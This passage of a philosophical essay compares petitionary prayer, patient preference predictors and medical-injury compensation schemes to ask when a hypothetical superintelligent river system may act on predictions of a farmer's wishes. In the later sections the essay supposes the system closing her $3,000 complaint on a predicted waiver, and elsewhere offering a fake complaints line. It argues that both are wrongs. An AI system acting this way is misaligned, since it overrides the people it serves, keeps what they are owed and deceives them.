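Pickup thinks this is a problem for most defences of prayer, arguably including Stump's. Asking may add only a little value, so prayer would work best for small things, but people think it more worthwhile to pray about cancer than about lost car keys. Nor does anyone who prays for a sick friend think her recovery is worth having only once someone requests it. Pickup suggests instead that some outcomes can't be ranked as better or worse, and that a prayer could then give God a reason to choose one of them.

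The inequality is quite sensible as a rule for a superintelligence, though. A system following it waits when unrequested help would be a nuisance, and helps without being asked when somebody is drowning. Pickup's own suggestion could apply too. If a pond and a hedge would each be good for Ana's farm in ways that nobody can compare, the system can't use its extra knowledge to work out which is better, so it has good reason to ask her.

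Some philosophers find the usual test too strict. In *How Could Prayer Make a Difference?* (2018), Caleb Cohoe argues that a request has been answered if the other party gave it weight in deciding. Peckham's *The Influence Aim Problem of Petitionary Prayer* (2020) mentions Cohoe's comparison with a husband who would have done something anyway but has another reason to do it because his wife asked.

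Whichever test is right for prayer, we can't use the usual one to determine whether someone has standing. Tuck, being honest, would have paid Nip whether or not Nip asked, so a demand from Nip would have failed the test even though he had the authority to make it. A demand would pass more easily if the debtor paid only when chased than if he always paid.

### Answers that come first

The philosopher Michael Dummett imagined hearing on the radio that his son's ship had sunk two hours earlier with few survivors, and at once praying that his son had not drowned. He thought this "the most natural thing in the world" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Asking Back*, 2012). In *God and Prayer*, Davison (2022) describes a similar experience. While his wife was having a new lump in her breast examined, he felt drawn to pray for a good report, although presumably the lump already was or wasn't cancer.

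Such prayers don't have to ask God to change the past. If God knew before the ship sank that the father would pray that afternoon, he could have steered the son towards a lifeboat because of that prayer. The rescue would come before the prayer but could still depend on it, since God would have known if the father had not been going to pray.

Whether this works depends on how God knows the future. On the view called middle knowledge, God knows what every person would freely do in any possible situation, and which situations will arise. He can therefore take everyone's prayers into account before he creates the world. Others think that God is outside time and sees all of history at once. Davison doubts that this leaves God room to respond, because if he sees the father's prayer, he also sees whether the son survives, and seems to have nothing left to decide. Davison has the same doubt about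 a God within time who simply foresees the future. Open theists hold that not even God can know what people will freely do, so he couldn't have saved the son in answer to a prayer he didn't yet know about.

A superintelligence would have, at best, the very good knowledge of probabilities that open theists allow God. That is often enough to act on a request before it is made. The National Catholic Register's *Is It Possible to Pray Across Time?* points out that doing so requires only knowing in time what the request will be. If your spouse asks you to order a pizza every Tuesday when you get home, then on a Tuesday afternoon you know, for practical purposes, that you will be asked again.

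Suppose you order the pizza from work, and your spouse asks for one while you are taking off your coat. You acted before the request and because of it. But if you walk in carrying the pizza, your spouse won't ask, and you have acted on a request your spouse would have made if you had come home without one. The father's prayer is like the first case, but only because he doesn't know what happened to his son. If a telegram about the rescue had reached him before he heard about the shipwreck, he would have thanked God and had nothing to ask for.

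Ana's case is like that of a spouse who is brought a pizza before asking for one, since she never made the demand that the system predicted. Her silence does little to test the prediction. A spouse who would have asked for soup may just eat the pizza. Similarly, Ana might have asked for clean drains, and the system won't learn this from her unless it gives her an easy way to say so.

When the system gives Ana help it doesn't owe her, there is also the difficulty that predicting a request is not the same as receiving one, so the prediction doesn't turn interference into an answer. The teacher might tell his student, "You would have come to me by Thursday," and the student could reply that the teacher could have waited until Thursday. A debt is different, because the system didn't need to predict a demand to justify paying Ana what it owed her.

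### The boy who never asks for a bath

Waiting to be asked can also be cruel. *Ask and It Will Be Given to You* (Murray and Meyers 1994) describes a small boy who comes to school dirty, in torn clothes that are too tight. His family is rich, but the children get food, clothes, baths and even shelter only if they specifically ask for them. The boy isn't interested in baths, so he doesn't ask for them.

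Murray and Meyers defend petitionary prayer, even though the story they tell counts against it. They think that having to ask stops people from imagining that they are self-sufficient, and that the pattern of answers teaches them what God wants. They also suggest how God might avoid behaving like the boy's parents. If he has middle knowledge, perhaps he would create only a world in which some people pray for their daily bread, so that he never has to withhold it. This is ingenious, but a river system couldn't do the same because it can't choose its farmers.

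*Why Petition an Omnipotent, Omniscient, Wholly Good God?* (Basinger, 1983) divides petitions into those about nature, such as calming a hurricane, those about other people's lives, and those about one's own. In a later discussion that Peckham quotes, Basinger says it is "never justifiable" for God to withhold basic needs such as food, health and shelter until people ask, if he can and would like to provide them. Peckham observes that Stump's answer doesn't seem to cover such needs, or the prevention of great evils, though many Christians care most about these when they pray.

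Stump more or less admits this. She says it is hard to know what to say about prayers for Guatemala after its earthquake, and that the answer must wait for more work on why God permits earthquakes.

Stump discusses a father with two children. One is healthy and often asks him for things, while the other is unable to see, hear or speak in the relevant ways and doesn't even know that he has a father. If the father gives the second child only what he asks for, he neglects the child who needs him more. If he gives him everything unasked, it looks as if he could have done the same for the healthy child. She concludes that the father should meet the second child's needs unasked, but that one of his first concerns must be to put the child in a position to ask.

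This is a good answer, and it matters for people as well as children. A superintelligence that waited for demands would favour those who already knew that it existed, what it had done and how to complain.

There are also gentler ways to protect people's independence. Peckham reports an objection by Nicholas Smith and Andrew Yip that defences like Stump's overlook that people might reach the right relationship without prayer. The teacher could encourage his student to argue with him in class. Choi (2016), in *Is Petitionary Prayer Superfluous?*, raises another problem, which Davison discusses, that some of the supposed benefits would follow if people merely believed God was answering them. If asking is valuable only as exercise, a system managing a river could give farmers a complaints line that changed nothing, provided they never found out. The farmers might get better at making complaints,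 but the system would be deceiving them.

### Prayers for other people

In Stump's example, the student, Jim, has a friend, John, who tells the teacher that Jim will fail the course unless he gets help. The teacher now has a better reply if Jim asks what right he has to interfere. But Stump doesn't think John's request lets the teacher do very much. Perhaps the most the teacher can do without meddling is to try, without pressure, to get Jim to ask for help himself.

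Not just anyone can ask on Jim's behalf, either. If John were only an acquaintance who had overheard Jim's telephone calls and asked the teacher to sort out Jim's problems with his parents, Jim could tell them both to mind their own business. John is protected from that response because Jim has willingly shared so much of his life with him. Stump applies this to Monica, who prayed for years that her son, the future Saint Augustine, would convert. On Stump's account, God answered her by arranging Augustine's life so that he eventually asked for salvation freely himself. Without her prayers, God might still have saved him, but more slowly or in another way.

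Basinger gives the example of Bill, who prays for the marriage of his friends Tom and Sue. Murray and Meyers quote Basinger's doubt that God would force the couple to reconcile for any reason, let alone mainly because Bill had asked. If God should leave Tom and Sue alone, Bill's prayer doesn't give God permission to interfere.

The opposite problem arises when somebody badly needs help. Davison imagines praying for a mother of five who has terminal cancer. If God heals her only because of the prayer, then without it she would have died because nobody happened to pray. Stump's reason for waiting doesn't apply here. The teacher waits for Jim's sake, and Jim himself suffers if he says nothing. The mother would suffer because other people didn't pray, and it is hard to see how letting her die would protect her will.

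The philosopher Richard Swinburne gives a different reason, that prayer makes people more responsible for one another. Davison accepts that this might sometimes be valuable but doubts that it is important enough to justify withholding significant goods, especially from third parties. He reaches much the same conclusion about the other defences he considers. They may explain why God waits in some cases, but not why he would let a person go without something she seriously needs because someone else hadn't asked. Basinger has also raised the worry that God would be using that person as a means to an end.

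### What can wait for Ana

Some things could wait until Ana asked. The system might know that she should stop growing barley, or that she would be happier if she made up with her brother. If it rearranged her farm and her family for her, she might soon have little to do except agree. It could instead offer help and drop the subject if she wasn't interested. Even then it would have to be careful, because a very good predictor might be able to make an offer she was almost certain to accept. Stump says that the teacher must draw out Jim's request in "genuinely uncoercive ways", and a superintelligence might easily get Ana to make a request that only seemed free.

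The system can't provide some things unless people ask for them. Stump argues of the Lord's Prayer that God couldn't bring about a kingdom of people who freely love him if nobody wanted it enough to pray for it. Similarly, the system could manage the river perfectly, but it couldn't get the farmers to manage the river themselves by doing it for them.

The system shouldn't wait to warn Ana about the water, rescue her from it or feed her if the harvest fails. Nor should it hold back her compensation in the hope that demanding it would do her good. If the tractor needs a new gearbox, the delay will make her miss the spring sowing. The system must also tell her that it flooded the field on purpose and where to complain, since otherwise she is like the child who doesn't know he has a father. And it shouldn't wait for Ana to call on behalf of a family downstream before warning them, even if calling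 might make her more public-spirited.

The system should tell Ana, without being asked, why it flooded her field, because she needs to know. But if its message also includes a reply to an objection she hasn't thought of yet, she would first encounter that objection in the system's words, already refuted, and might never work out what she thought herself. If the objection is sound, the system should correct its mistake at once. If it isn't, the system could hold its reply until she objects, without depriving her of anything she is owed.

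### A request is not a claim

Waiting like this could protect Ana's will without giving her any standing. Zookeepers hide food so that bears have to look for it and don't become listless. They do this for the bears' sake, but they don't think the bears have the authority to demand food. A superintelligence could likewise make farmers ask for things only because asking is good for them.

Davison distinguishes two ways of reading Stump. On one, God waits to be asked because of the effects that unrequested help would have on people and on their friendship with him. On the other, he waits because he properly respects their freedom, whatever the effects. If only the effects matter, and the teacher knows that his call won't harm Jim, he has no reason not to call. If respect matters, the schedule is Jim's to draw up, and "Who asked you?" is more than a healthy reflex, because the teacher needed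 Jim's permission.

That reply is a demand, even though Stump uses it to explain a practice of making requests. A person who prays for help admits that he depends on God, and Stump thinks it is good for him to be uncertain of the answer and grateful if he gets what he asked for. If Ana had to ask nicely for her $40,000 after every flood, and could never be sure of getting it, she would probably stay alert and might be very grateful when the money came, but the system would be treating its debt to her as a favour.

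## Acting on a prediction of what a patient would choose

Ana can at least ask, but some hospital patients can't say anything, so other people have to work out what they would want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a married woman of 26, called S, whose heart stops. The lack of oxygen severely injures her brain, and six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

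The usual rule, which doctors and lawyers call substituted judgment, is that relatives should choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this rule into a factual question about what the patient would decide if she could and a moral claim that her doctors should act on the answer. A computer program might help with the factual question, but even if it were always right, the moral claim would still need an argument.

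### From surveys to emails

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a program called the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, it would start with a large survey. People would give their age, sex, religion, education and so on, describe their health, values and relevant experiences, and say what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations. The program would identify which characteristics go with which choices and use them to estimate how likely a patient like S was to want a treatment. It might report, for example, that most young women of her background would refuse further tube feeding.

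Rid and Wendler also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, which would replace the survey with material about S herself. Its program would be a language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, trained further on her emails, blog posts, social media and health records. Ideally she would also have answered medical questionnaires while she was well, or played games that made her trade one value against another. Her relatives could add what they knew.

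The personalised predictor would estimate which treatments S would want, how she would want others to decide for her (for instance, how much to involve her family), and how certain she was and how strongly she felt. It might predict that she would want the feeding to continue even if most women like her wouldn't. The predictor is still mostly a proposal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they are working on a detailed prototype but haven't finished it.

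### How often relatives are right

Nobody can check a guess about S by asking her, so researchers ask patients who can still answer what they would want in imaginary emergencies, and separately ask a relative or other surrogate to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. Over 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain the patient's life.

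In a review, surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help significantly. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) suggests that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know. However, a small 1994 study listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* linked earlier discussion to much better predictions.

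Predictions can also be right for a high percentage of patients and still miss most of those who would choose unusually. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about a clot-dissolving drug for stroke. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly in 96% of cases. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been correct in 97.5% of cases. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

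Earp and colleagues report that in a first test of a statistical predictor, a prototype by Starke and colleagues was up to 70.6% accurate. This is slightly better than the surrogates' 68%, but the two figures come from different tests, so the gap is little evidence that the predictor is more accurate.

### Simulating a named person

Researchers have run much larger tests of language models outside medicine. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played games for money. The researchers then gave a model the information about one person at a time, without that person's answers to the questions being tested, and told it to answer as that person would. The current version of the study uses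 Claude Opus 5.5. The results below are for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

| Source of the answer | Matched the person's own answer |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given demographics only | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
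| Smaller model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Even the best of these models missed about a quarter of the answers. People changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, so some misses are expected. Predictions from demographics alone were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, so a predictor that relies mainly on demographics may do poorly.

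Earp and colleagues credit a study of this kind with an accuracy of about 85%. That figure is the model's score divided by how often people agree with themselves, not the share of answers the model gets right. For example, a model that matches 69.4% of people's answers would score 87% if people match 79.5% of their own.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, had less encouraging results. They built a simulation of each person from that person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with the same people, measuring 164 outcomes. They scored each simulated answer by how close it came to the real one, so an answer one point off on a seven-point scale scored 0.833. The simulations averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 when the same model was given only the person's demographics and 0.734 when it was given no information about the person.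 The full simulations were somewhat better at predicting who would score higher than whom, but their average correlation with people's real answers was only about 0.2.

The choice of questions probably explains some of the difference between the two studies. An interview about someone's life gives many clues to her answers on politics, religion and family. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Peng and colleagues deliberately tested people on new material. In the games that Park and colleagues ran for real money, none of the simulations prompted with richer information predicted a player's choices better than the average for the whole sample did. If Ana were deciding whether to give up money that the river system owed her, her decision might be more like those games than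 like a survey question about religion.

### The people a predictor misses

Earp and colleagues accept that the original predictor works for an individual only if her preferences are close enough to the average for people like her. The personalised version is meant to remove this limit, but the evidence that it can is mixed. Peng and colleagues found that simulated people differed from one another less than real people did on 154 of 164 outcomes. The simulations also tended to be less accurate for people with less education or income, and for people whose politics weren't moderate.

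Park and colleagues found that using interviews and surveys reduced these problems a good deal. Accuracy then varied across education and income groups no more than people's own consistency did. But the simulated answers had only 87% of the spread of the real ones. A model that pulls answers towards the middle is likely to be least accurate for people whose views are far from it.

A prediction can also be right about someone for a bad reason. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders telling doctors not to resuscitate them, partly because of historical mistrust. A program could learn this pattern and correctly predict that a patient would refuse such an order. It might then record that she wanted every possible treatment, when in fact she didn't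 trust the hospital. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor, but interviewees also worried that hospitals might use one to deny expensive care, or that it might be biased against minorities. They wanted surrogates to decide how it was used.

Patients also change their minds. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a review found that about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. A perfect record of what S wanted at 25 might therefore be a poor guide to what she would want now.

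### Statistics about other people

Even if the program is right about S, some critics of the original predictor, including John and Sharadin, think that acting on its answer could fail to respect her. On a strong version of this view, other people should decide for her using only reasons, values and evidence that she would have taken into account herself. S might refuse a feeding tube because she dreaded dependence, but presumably not because most women her age would refuse one. O'Neil asks only that the prediction rest on information that S would regard as connected to her preferences, or at least wouldn't reject.

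The personalised predictor is partly a response to this objection, since a patient's emails and past decisions are much closer to her reasons than her age is. But a program can have someone's emails and still rely on her age. In the study by Peng and colleagues, simulations given all of a person's answers were closer to simulations given only her demographics than to the person herself. Park and colleagues found the opposite when they combined interviews with surveys, though by a small margin. So whether a personalised predictor answers the objection depends on how it works in practice, as well as on what data its designers give it.

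Critics also say that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't ask this of relatives. If S had recently told her husband that she would never want a feeding tube, he could report this without understanding why, and nobody would think he had failed to respect her. This is a fair point, but the comparison is too generous to the machine. The husband's report has authority because he is passing on what S said about feeding tubes, whereas a program that infers her wishes from her shopping and her blog is working out something she never said.

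### Preferences about who decides

Mainz raises a different objection, that people care how others reach decisions about them as well as what they decide. S might want the feeding to stop but hate the idea of a program working this out from her old social media posts. Or she might prefer her husband to decide, even if he was more likely to get it wrong. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their families after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. They treat this proportion as small, although it is more than one in five.

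They reply that the program could try to predict these preferences too, and that in any case people could decline it in advance. The second reply is better because it relies on something S would actually have done. If the hospital merely predicted that she would have agreed to the program, Mainz could repeat his objection to that prediction. Earp and colleagues list several options for patients who never expressed a view, such as asking a relative for permission or not using the program, but don't choose between them.

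### A transfusion and some salt

*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) begins with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. There are two reasons to doubt that her hypothetical consent helps justify the transfusion, even though it seems natural to say that doctors may go ahead because she would have agreed.

The first is that consent is a normative power, an ability to change what other people may do by deciding to allow it. Like other powers, it has an effect only if someone uses it. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which cannot quench thirst.

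The second doubt takes the form of an argument:

1. Doctors may give the transfusion because the patient would have consented.
2. She would have consented because she wants to live.
3. So doctors may give it because she wants to live.
4. Her hypothetical consent therefore adds nothing.

Enoch accepts the first three steps but rejects the last. The patient might have consented because she feared death, always obeys doctors or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion would be permissible in each case, what matters is that she would have agreed, whatever her reason. Similarly, we can explain a biological process by saying a substance dissolves in water, without knowing which physical structure makes it dissolve.

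This shows only that hypothetical consent could matter. To find out when it does, Enoch asks why we want real consent and finds two reasons. One is that people should be able to live by the commitments that are most their own, which he calls nonalienation. The other is that some decisions are theirs to make, which he calls sovereignty.

Enoch illustrates the first with two unconscious patients who would both have refused a blood transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids it, and the other is terrified of needles. The second patient may well see his fear as a nuisance he'd like to be rid of, so Enoch thinks doctors may give him the transfusion. Giving it to the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling, because it goes against something central to who she is. Acting on what she would have said helps to protect this, even though she can't say it.

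To illustrate sovereignty, Enoch imagines that his daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. Nothing he deeply cares about depends on the salt, but it is his dinner, and once he has insisted, she should respect his decision. She could not justify refusing by telling him that he would have decided differently under better conditions. Enoch objects in the same way to a dictatorship that fits all its subjects' deepest commitments but gives them no say.

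This supports using predictors in medicine, within limits. S can't decide anything now, so her doctors have no decision of hers to overrule. A good prediction could keep them from treating her in a way she would have found abhorrent. That benefit matters a great deal, and doctors can cite it without claiming that she consented.

### Why a release has to happen

Enoch's point about powers also applies to releasing someone from a debt. A pollster may be 99% sure who will win an election, and be right, but nobody takes office because of a poll. Similarly, the system learns something about Ana from a forecast that she would release it, but the forecast doesn't cancel its debt to her.

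The system may act on a text from Ana's phone saying "forget the drains" even if it is only 99% sure that she sent it, but it may not act on an equally confident prediction that she would say this if asked. One could object that the system has only evidence in both cases. But the text is evidence that she has actually released the debt. If she sent it, the debt is gone, whereas correctly predicting her answer without ever asking her leaves the debt in place.

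Predicting that Ana will demand money is different, because the system, like Tuck, can pay what it owes without acting on her behalf. But only she can waive the debt or decide to fight over it. Suppose the system is sure she would take a dispute to a panel of local people, and files the case in her name. Her neighbours would then hear an accusation presented as hers, though she never made it.

Enoch cites the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would happily lend you a book if you asked, but would resent it if you took it without asking. Even if you correctly predicted that he would say yes, you could still wrong him by acting on that prediction.

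### The complaint about the drains

Suppose Ana complains to the system that its payment didn't cover the broken drains under her field, which will cost $3,000 to repair. The system knows that she hates paperwork and is relieved that her cousin's house stayed dry. It calculates a 99% chance that she would drop the complaint if it asked her, so it closes the complaint. Suppose too that this prediction is correct.

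She never released the system, so it still owes her whatever the drains entitle her to, and its records are wrong. She can demand the money in February, when the field is under water again, which she couldn't do if she had waived it in October. But if the system goes by its records and refuses, she will be $3,000 worse off without having agreed to give up the money.

She has also lost a decision that was hers, as Enoch did with the salt, and the prediction being correct doesn't give it back. Waiving the money would have been generous of her, but instead a debtor kept it. She might also have attached a condition, such as a phone call before the next flood.

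No one has told her whether she was right about the drains, either. She could easily not care about the $3,000 and still want the system to admit that it had missed them, so a prediction about the money doesn't settle whether she wants that admission.

Even if the prediction is right, Ana might have dropped the complaint because her last three got nowhere. The system would then be using the effects of its own past neglect to justify neglecting her again. If it has treated her well, her answer could still depend on how and when it asked, which it controls. She might agree to drop the complaint on a sunny morning after a friendly message, but refuse in the week when the repair bill arrives.

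The losses look larger if the system does this to everybody. Suppose 10,000 farmers each have a complaint worth $3,000, and the system is 99% sure that each would waive it. If it closes all the complaints, it keeps $30 million, though no farmer has released it from paying. If it is right as often as it expects to be, about 100 of the farmers would have insisted on their money. The system won't learn who they are because it didn't ask, and they may well be the unusual people whom predictors tend to miss.

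A hospital's predictor might have no stake in the result, though the surrogates who worried about expensive care doubted this. The river system does have a stake, because it is the debtor and every waiver it predicts saves it money. People would be suspicious of a bank that kept its customers' deposits because it was confident they would have donated them.

If Ana could reopen the complaint just by replying, closing it would do much less damage, and the system would come closer to passing the test of whether her refusal or complaint changes what it does. But the system would need to tell her that it had closed the complaint. Leaving the complaint open and asking her would be better still.

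### Ana can answer

Earp and colleagues explain why nobody can confirm a prediction about someone like S. There may be no record of what she wanted, and she can't say now and never will if she dies. Even if she recovered, what she said then might differ from what she would have said before. People turn to predictions in her case because they have nothing better to go on.

Ana is at home with her phone, so the system can ask her whether she waives the complaint. Once she answers, it doesn't need the prediction. The medical proposals are mainly for cases where there is nobody to ask, so they give little support to closing her complaint.

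Answering does take some of her attention. If the system asked about every bent fence post, she would soon be sick of it, and she might be glad to let it settle small things by guessing. She could tell it to do so with an instruction such as "don't bother me about anything under $50." Giving that instruction would be her own act, and she could withdraw it the next week. The system could even suggest the instruction, as long as it waited for her reply.

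Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a personalised predictor could draft an advance directive for people while they are still well, which they would then correct and approve. This would spare patients most of the tedious work and leave the decision to them. The river system could similarly draft a waiver of the $3,000 for Ana to sign, change or delete.

She was asleep on the night of the flood. If there was really no time to wake her, her position was a little like the unconscious patient's, and the system could have used a guess about her wishes to decide which gate to open first or whether to move her tractor. Once she woke up, a guess would no longer be a good enough basis for such decisions. Doctors can give an unconscious patient blood because she would probably want it, but if she has come round before the next bag, they have to ask her.

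## Accident compensation and hospital apologies that need no claim

Hospitals sometimes injure patients, and most of those patients can say what they want done about it. In many countries they get compensation only if they can show that somebody was at fault, which may mean going to court. New Zealand compensates injured people regardless of fault, and some American hospitals admit an error and offer money before the patient complains. Both approaches are close to what the river system did for Ana. Researchers have asked some of the patients what else they wanted.

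### New Zealand's accident scheme

New Zealand has had a public accident scheme since 1974. It covers injuries from falls, car crashes and medical treatment, and it pays whether or not anyone was careless. In exchange, people can't sue for compensation for injuries it covers. They can still ask a court for exemplary damages, which punish outrageous behaviour, but few cases qualify.

Suppose a surgeon damages a nerve in a patient's hand. Her doctor sends a claim to the Accident Compensation Corporation, the public body that runs the scheme. The corporation decides whether the treatment caused the injury and whether the injury was more than an ordinary consequence of the treatment. If it accepts the claim, it pays towards her care and replaces 80% of her earnings while she can't work. If it refuses, she can ask for a review and then appeal to a court. Until 2005, some claims depended on whether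 a health professional had made an error, but they no longer do.

She has a right to the money, so she is better off than the servants of Nowheresville, who could only hope for a reward. But her right is against the corporation, which had no part in treating her hand, and the surgeon may never have to speak to her.

If she wants the surgeon to explain himself, she can complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, an independent official who doesn't award compensation. The commissioner can find an advocate to help her, arrange mediation or investigate. Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management's *Healthcare in New Zealand* explains that when the complaint is about the quality of care, the commissioner gets advice from an independent expert in the provider's field. The commissioner then gives an opinion on whether the provider breached the code of patients' rights. The commissioner also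 controls access to disciplinary proceedings.

Patients in New Zealand can use either route, both or neither, so their choice reveals something about what they want. Marie Bismark, a doctor and lawyer, led research on 398 complaints to the commissioner about admissions to public hospitals in 1998. Reviewers judged that medical care had injured the patient in 254 of these cases, and 154 of those complaints were detailed enough to show what the writer wanted.

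Half of the 154 complainants wanted something put right so that nobody else would suffer the same harm. They usually wanted the hospital to change how it worked, and only 6% of the letters asked for a review of the clinician's competence. Letters could ask for several things. About a third (34%) asked for an explanation, 18% for compensation, 12% for punishment or discipline, and 10% for an apology. Scoop's *Complaints inspired by concern for future patients* quotes a woman who complained "to help raise the standard of health in our beautiful country" after her mother died of undiagnosed liver cancer.

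Families of injured babies and children were the only group that asked for an explanation or apology more often than for changes. Many people who wanted an explanation also asked whether they could have prevented the harm themselves, and paying them would not have answered that question.

These percentages show that some people want things other than money badly enough to write to a commissioner about them. But we can't conclude that injured people care little about money, because the letters went to an office that doesn't pay any.

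### Hospitals that own up first

*The power and pain of words* (2025), an article on how hospitals talk to patients after harming them, dates the change in American practice to 2001, when the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, began requiring them to tell patients about unexpected outcomes. The University of Michigan Health System started its own programme that year. According to I.M. Matters' *Disclosing medical errors does not increase malpractice claims* (2010), the health system looked for errors, told patients about the ones it found and offered compensation when it was at fault.

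Programmes of this kind are now called communication-and-resolution programmes. *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* sets out what they promise. If poor care caused the harm, the patient gets an apology and a fair offer. If the care was reasonable but things still went wrong, she gets an honest explanation but no offer. The hospital is also supposed to learn from what happened and quickly improve its care.

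*Liability claims and costs before and after implementation of a medical error disclosure program* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2010) uses records from 1995 to 2007 to compare claims against the Michigan hospitals before and after the programme was fully running.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
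| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The hospitals' total liability costs fell by 59%, and legal costs by 61%. The programme may not explain the whole drop, since malpractice claims were falling across Michigan towards the end of the period. The hospitals also had their own insurance company and often took legal responsibility themselves, which makes it easier to be frank.

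Fewer claims are good for a hospital, but they don't necessarily mean that its patients were treated fairly. A patient has little reason to claim after an honest explanation and a fair offer, or after accepting a poor offer because she was tired and behind on the rent. Payments to patients also fell by 59%, but we can't tell from the figures how much of this was because the hospital injured fewer people and how much was because injured people got less. The river system could likewise have excellent records while paying each farmer the smallest sum she wouldn't dispute.

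### What the patients said

*Patients' Experiences With Communication-and-Resolution Programs After Medical Injury* (Moore, Bismark and Mello, 2017) is based on interviews with 27 patients, three relatives and ten staff at three American hospitals with such programmes. None of the patients or relatives could still sue, because they had accepted a settlement or the time limit had passed. In 27 of the 30 cases, the injury was due to error and the hospital had paid compensation.

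Eighteen of the 30 thought the experience was positive overall, and 16 thought the compensation was adequate. Seventeen complained that the hospital hadn't been proactive enough in making its offer. The group strongly wanted to know what the hospital had done to stop the same thing happening again, but 24 said nobody had told them anything.

A good predictor could easily deal with these last two complaints by paying sooner and telling people what it had changed. But the patients also had a strong need to be heard, and they expected the doctor in charge to listen without interrupting. UNSW's *Patients who suffer medical injury want to be heard* (2017) adds that it helped most when the doctor who had made the mistake was the one listening. A system that sends Ana a reply before she has made her complaint has answered her without first listening to her.

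Of the 40 people interviewed, 35 found it helpful to include the patient's lawyer in these conversations. Although the talks are meant to be friendly, people evidently still like to have someone there on their side.

Thirty patients and relatives is a small sample, and four in ten of those invited didn't take part. The hospitals' own administrators chose whom to invite, though they had to follow the researchers' criteria.

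The Betsy Lehman Center's *One Last Thing* covers a larger group of people who had experienced a medical error. Of those who heard nothing from the hospital afterwards, 50% were still angry years later, compared with 7% of those who could discuss the error openly with the people who had treated them. Hospitals may well find it easier to talk openly about a small mistake than a terrible one, so open discussion probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

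*Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism About Communication-And-Resolution Programs* (2017) studied four hospitals, using records kept by programme staff and surveys of the clinicians involved. Mello, one of the researchers, says in Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology does not lead to increase in lawsuits* that the programmes more often get staff talking to patients about things that weren't errors. The investigations also led to some sensible changes, such as radio tags on surgical sponges and colour-coded socks for patients likely to fall.

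More recent work mostly shows how hard it is to do this reliably. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, point out that most harm comes from failures in how teams and systems work, and that people naturally avoid drawing attention to themselves when something goes wrong. *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm* says that hospitals still don't run these programmes consistently, and calls for standard measures of how well they work. There is also little research on what patients think of them. *Patients at the centre after a health care incident* started with 13,989 search results and included 16 studies of how hospitals communicate and make non-financial amends.

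In the Australian state of Victoria, the law requires hospitals to tell patients and families about serious harm, apologise, and explain what they are doing to prevent it in future (Adams, Bowditch and colleagues, 2026, *Patient and Family Perspectives on Statutory Duty of Candour Following Serious Adverse Patient Safety Events*). The law can't ensure that the apology is sincere. But a hospital that keeps quiet breaks the law, whereas under a voluntary programme it would break only its own policy.

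### A say that cannot change the decision

Patients may value a hearing even when it cannot get them a better result. In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley ran an experiment in which students were set a goal for a task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter decided on the goal, some could give it only afterwards, when it was too late to make any difference, and some had no say. The students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it was fairer than those who never spoke did.

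*Action or opportunity*, a later laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, separated having the chance to speak from actually speaking. Having the chance predicted how fair people thought the procedure was, but speaking didn't. This fits the idea that Tuck respects Nip's authority over a debt as long as Nip's objection would count, even if Nip never objects.

The psychologist Tom Tyler has studied people who go to court and found that, besides winning, they want to take part, have a neutral person decide, hear the reasons and be treated with respect. They are also more willing to accept a decision that goes against them if they think the procedure was fair.

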